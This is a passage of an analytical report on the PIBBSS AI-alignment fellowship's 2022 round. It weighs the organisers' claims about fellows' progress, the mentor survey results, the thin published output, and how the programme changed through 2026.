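In December 2022, Ammann and TJ reported that one fellow was organising a workshop on AI risk for the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field whose researchers study living systems by trying to recreate their processes artificially. The fellow was probably Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex, first author of the paper on the intentional stance. The ALIFE 2023 website lists McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley as organisers of a special session on "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". McGregor is the only one of the three with a known link to PIBBSS, but no public source confirms that he was a 2022 fellow.

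The conference took place in Sapporo and online from 24 to 28 July 2023. Greig (2023), in *Call for submissions*, particularly encouraged AI safety researchers who wouldn't otherwise have considered the conference, and offered $500 for the session's best presentation. The suggested topics included theories of agency, collective behaviour and "digital neuroscience", the study of what goes on inside trained or evolved agents. Greig also advertised a separate workshop on the last day, with presentations and a panel discussion by researchers from both fields. His notice doesn't name the workshop's organisers, but they probably also organised the special session, because the workshop's website had the same name as the session. *Controlling creations*, a diary of the conference's last day, includes profiles of Ammann and of Wentworth, whose telephone theorem was the subject of a talk at the fellows'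 first retreat.

Three other fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for researchers who study natural systems, especially physicists and biologists. No published version is known. LessWrong's list of PIBBSS posts, which runs into 2026, doesn't include one, although its intended readers would be more likely to come across it in a journal.

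## How did the organisers judge the results?

Ammann and TJ published their retrospective about three months after the fellowship ended. They thought the fellowship was worth running again and had already applied for funding to do so. That gave them a reason to present it favourably, but they also described its failures in some detail.

### What the fellows gained

The organisers judged that, of the 20 fellows, 6 to 10 made interesting progress on promising research and 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also believed the fellowship made a large difference to 12 fellows. The organisers don't define "interesting" or "significant", and the wide ranges suggest they were unsure about several fellows.

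The exposure figure of 11 to 15 fellows is the most believable, because Ammann and TJ also report how much the fellows knew at the start. Six knew almost nothing about AI risk, ten had heard of it but hadn't met the technical arguments, and four had already met them. So 16 fellows had a lot to learn. If the 11 to 15 all came from these 16, the programme reached 69% to 94% of them, which is plausible after a six-week reading group, two retreats and a summer with an alignment researcher.

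The figure of 12 is harder to support, since it depends on what people would have done without the fellowship. The organisers justify it by saying that many of the 12 had had little or no contact with alignment before. But all of them had applied to an alignment fellowship, and some might have entered the field another way.

PIBBSS received 121 applications, set work tasks for about 60 people, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. It could have used the other 20 or so interviewees as a comparison group by asking them a year later what they were working on. The comparison would have been rough, because PIBBSS presumably picked the candidates it thought most promising, but it would have given some idea of how many fellows were heading for alignment anyway. PIBBSS hasn't published anything like this.

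By December, some fellows had changed their research direction or career, some had taken jobs, and some were helping to bring others into the field. The organisers also counted three to five long-term collaborations. Before the summer, they had worried that people from such varied fields would be less likely to commit to alignment. Hubinger had the same worry when the Long-Term Future Fund decided to fund the fellowship. The organisers saw no sign of lower commitment, but admitted that it was largely too early to tell.

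### The mentor survey

Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey about whether the fellowship had been a good use of their time compared with what they would otherwise have done. Eight called it equally good or better, and six of those eight called it strictly better. With so few people, the four missing answers could change the result quite a lot:

| Mentor's answer | Of the 10 who replied | If the other 4 all disagreed | If the other 4 all agreed |
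| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good or better | 80% | 57% | 86% |
| Strictly better | 60% | 43% | 71% |

One of the mentors, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the summer and was probably one of the four. Excluding him, at least 62% of mentors didn't regret taking part, and at least 46% preferred it to their usual work.

The survey is weaker evidence about the research itself. Mentors said they had gained by developing their own thinking, meeting possible collaborators and making concrete progress with a fellow. A mentor could gain a lot from a summer of good conversations even if the project made no progress. The mentors had also volunteered and helped choose the projects, so they were likely to be sympathetic.

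### Why theory seemed to go better

The organisers thought that agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds had most consistently produced valuable progress. They attributed this to shared vocabulary. A decision theorist or a physicist who studies complex systems already asks similar questions to alignment theorists, in similar terms, so PIBBSS only had to steer such researchers towards the versions that mattered for AI.

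Foundational work on prosaic alignment was the most difficult. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning must first work out, for example, whether a gene is like a weight in the network or like a circuit made of many weights. The organisers thought that researchers didn't yet understand such correspondences well enough, so fellows had to build new concepts before they could transfer anything. Shimi had warned in a "pre-mortem" that people from different fields might talk past each other, and they came closest to doing so in this work.

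Many of these fellows also knew too little about machine learning, and the teaching hadn't made up for it. The prosaic projects that did well were mostly by fellows who already had machine-learning experience. There were only five projects, so this is weak evidence. The pattern also raises some doubt about the fellowship's premise, because a fellow with a machine-learning background might have done well without drawing on biology.

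The size of the difference between the areas is hard to estimate. The three theoretical areas had 11 fellows, and the organisers thought that about half of those projects had gained momentum. If "momentum" means the same as "interesting progress", that accounts for five or six fellows. Since 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress in total, between none and five of the other nine did, so theory may have done far better than everything else or no better. The stronger evidence of a difference is that mentors were noticeably less excited about the foundational prosaic projects afterwards.

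Theory may also have had an easier test to pass. A philosopher can make progress by finding a sharper question, whereas someone who proposes an explanation of how neural networks learn can often check it and find that it's wrong. Ammann later came to a similar view. In a comment on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), she wrote that researchers doing theory alone are badly placed to tell whether they are making progress. She had seen many compelling theoretical ideas lead nowhere because nobody had been forced to test them. She also "wasn't entirely happy" with PIBBSS's concrete research outputs after its first two years.

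Ammann and TJ acknowledged in 2022 that even good theory helps with alignment only indirectly. It might help people foresee how AI will behave, or give later researchers better concepts for specifying goals and interpreting models, but somebody still has to turn it into a method. A commenter on Kidd's post doubted that anyone would. The commenter thought AI companies would probably go ahead with easier methods that only work if AI improves gradually, whatever the theorists found.

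### Little published work

The organisers thought the main thing to improve was the amount of published output. They were fairly happy with the research itself, but not enough of it had been written up for others to read by the end of the summer. They planned to add more structure to encourage fellows to write more, and sooner.

A reader on the EA Forum didn't see why the retrospective praised three pieces of research without linking to any of them. In a reply on her EA Forum profile, Ammann said that individual projects were outside the scope of the post and much of the work was unpublished. Some teams were still checking their results or considering whether publication could be harmful. Other projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's research and might never have a public output. PIBBSS wanted to leave decisions about publication to the fellows and mentors, but it offered to discuss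 a more detailed evaluation privately with anyone assessing the programme.

These are reasonable grounds for not publishing a draft, but not for leaving out a title and two-sentence description of each project whose fellow agreed to share them. Without these, outsiders couldn't judge whether 6 to 10 was generous or harsh.

In 2023, PIBBSS fixed most of this with its new reports and symposium. Its retrospective names all 18 fellows, describes their projects, and mentions only one who submitted no written work. Nora and Dusan were "considerably more excited" about the research than in 2022, and thought the reports had helped. PIBBSS's retrospective on the 2024 round reports more work ready for publication, and links to a recorded presentation for nearly every fellow. One mentor called a 2024 paper "70th percentile" for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally),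 which is modest praise but more specific than anything in the 2022 retrospective.

It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reports, because PIBBSS made other changes at the same time that could also have led to better work. It chose more experienced fellows, after finding that inexperienced ones had struggled in 2022 and needed more structure, and it brought everyone together in Prague.

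### Machine-learning teaching

Besides adding to the teaching, the organisers planned to give more help to prosaic projects and to prefer applicants with some machine-learning background for those projects. By 2024, PIBBSS reported that fellows were working more with current AI systems. At least 6 of the 12 projects that year were about language models, compared with two experimental or applied machine-learning projects in 2022.

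One of the 2024 fellows, Matthew Clarke, came from biomedical research. He studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that these features don't occur independently. PIBBSS had found this kind of move, from biology into the details of machine learning, difficult in 2022. The problem remained, since PIBBSS still listed technical support for experiments among the things it needed to improve.

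### Academic incentives

Many fellows had supervisors, careers and other commitments to think about. The organisers thought this sometimes reduced the time fellows gave to their projects and influenced which topics they chose. It also led some fellows to aim for academic papers when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner. In response, the organisers planned to take more care over accepting people with conflicting incentives and to encourage fellows to release intermediate results.

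PIBBSS carried out the second part through its reports and symposium. But it also chose more late-stage PhD students and postdocs and, in 2024, an assistant professor of mathematics. These fellows presumably care at least as much about academic papers as the 2022 fellows did. Output improved anyway, so the incentives may have mattered less than the lack of deadlines.

PIBBSS's funding request on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, lists a paper that started in the 2022 fellowship and came out at CogSci 2024, a cognitive science conference. The paper, whose first author is Kai Sandbrink, is about whether reinforcement learning can model how learning changes over development, using an internal source of motivation that adapts over time. This closely matches the project on how brains shape their own rewards, so one of the three pieces of work the organisers singled out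 probably led to a publication. It took two years, but it reached cognitive scientists who may never read an alignment forum.

### Few social theorists

The last failure was in recruitment. Judging by the applications, PIBBSS had attracted plenty of philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, and a fair number of biologists and computational social scientists. It had done badly with legal and political theorists, institutional economists and analytical sociologists. The organisers called this a missed opportunity but didn't include a specific remedy in their plans for 2023.

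The 2023 round included a law professor, Gabriel Weil, whose paper argues that courts could use tort law to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. But Nora and Dusan found that most of that year's projects drew on natural and biological systems, and said PIBBSS had gained more traction with researchers in those fields. None of the 12 projects in 2024 was mainly about law, politics or economic institutions.

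### From tentative ideas to new programmes

In 2022, the organisers also considered experiments such as letting some fellows work without a mentor, since mentors were scarce. A handful did so in 2023, in cases where PIBBSS was excited about the fellow's proposal and had evidence that they could work alone. Nora and Dusan thought this had gone well.

Another suggestion was to open the pre-fellowship reading group to outsiders. PIBBSS did this with a public reading group called "Key Phenomena in AI Risk", and its later Manifund request included money for three reading groups a year. The organisers had been pleasantly surprised by how well they could introduce newcomers to AI risk, so it made sense to offer the material to people who couldn't give up a summer.

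The affiliate programme, which began in January 2024, was a bigger change. It supports researchers for six months or more while they develop their own ideas, and pairs theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. Its best-known result is by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much a system must remember to predict what comes next. They found that when transformers are trained on data from a known process, their internal activity has the same geometric pattern as the beliefs of an ideal predictor.

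This is close to what the fellows working on prosaic foundations were attempting in 2022. Shai had more time and expert engineering help. As Ammann pointed out, he also started with fairly mature ideas, so his success doesn't mean that any of the 2022 projects would have worked with another six months.

### Where the 2022 fellows are now

PIBBSS hasn't published a follow-up on the whole 2022 group. Public sources contain some information about four people who were, or probably were, among the 20.

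Herrmann, now a philosophy professor, describes himself as a decision theorist and philosopher of AI. The University of Groningen's *D.A. Herrmann, Dr* page lists a paper on why researchers still have no reliable lie detector for language models. He credits the fellowship with helping him connect academic philosophy and AI safety. The organisers wanted this sort of change in trajectory, although Herrmann stayed in his own field and brought alignment questions into it.

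Kirchner, formerly at OpenAI, is now a researcher at Anthropic, according to PrincInt (PIBBSS's current name). He also mentored Nischal Mainali, a 2023 fellow who applied methods from neuroscience to language models. If Kirchner was a fellow in 2022, he became a mentor within a year.

Sandbrink, probably the fellow who worked on the CogSci paper, was a doctoral student at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Kai Sandbrink* page describes research that uses deep reinforcement learning to study human behaviour, which is closer to psychology than to alignment. But Sandbrink writes on the Future of Life Institute's *Kai Sandbrink* page that AI researchers have a responsibility to take AI's risks seriously.

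The fourth, probably Simon McGregor, was planning a workshop at the 2023 artificial life conference. Nora and Dusan report that the workshop took place, that a PIBBSS alumnus helped lead it, and that it produced many promising contacts.

All four have stayed in touch with AI safety in some way, but they are the easiest to find because they published, gave testimonials or organised events. A fellow who went back to genomics and stopped working on AI would leave no trace in these sources. Four out of 20 is therefore a minimum, and is weak evidence about whether 12 was right.

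### What outside support adds

Kidd is one of the few people outside PIBBSS to have published reasons for backing it. He helps run MATS, another training programme for alignment researchers, and in September 2024 he gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund. He argued that PIBBSS supports speculative basic research that other institutions neglect, and that this research could be critical if alignment proves harder than he expects. He also thought PIBBSS was better suited than MATS to developing "Connectors", people who can link abstract theory to experiments.

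The successes Kidd mentions are Shai's work on computational mechanics, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Weil's on tort law. Shai was an affiliate, and Soto and Weil were fellows in 2023, so none of them is evidence about the 2022 round. Kidd says he doesn't really know how to evaluate research of this kind and hadn't examined how PIBBSS selects applicants. His donation shows that PIBBSS had earned a good reputation by 2024, but it is barely relevant to the organisers' claims about their first summer.

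Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might give up unusual ideas for mainstream interpretability. Ammann, who had stepped down from running PIBBSS that June, replied that she wanted about 10–15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning and would start to worry above 20%. The 2022 group already roughly met that target, with 2 of its 20 fellows on experimental or applied projects. Her complaint about untested theory therefore seems to be as much about how the other 18 worked as about the number of experimenters.

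### The programme in 2026

The fellowship has kept its basic design and most of the changes made in 2023. PIBBSS's call for the Cape Town round, which is due to end in February 2027, offers about 20 researchers a mentor, a shared office, opening and closing retreats, and a final symposium. The stipend is still $3,000 a month, but it now comes with accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. For the London round that summer, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing.

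The organisation has also moved further into the mathematics of machine learning. It advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute in Toronto to understand neural networks using ideas such as renormalisation, a method physicists use to relate a system's behaviour at different scales. In 2022, fellows had found it hard to apply ideas from physics, among others, to machine learning in 12 weeks.

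PIBBSS says its alumni now work in government, universities and AI companies' safety teams. About a quarter of the alumni were 2022 fellows, but PIBBSS doesn't break these jobs down by fellowship year.
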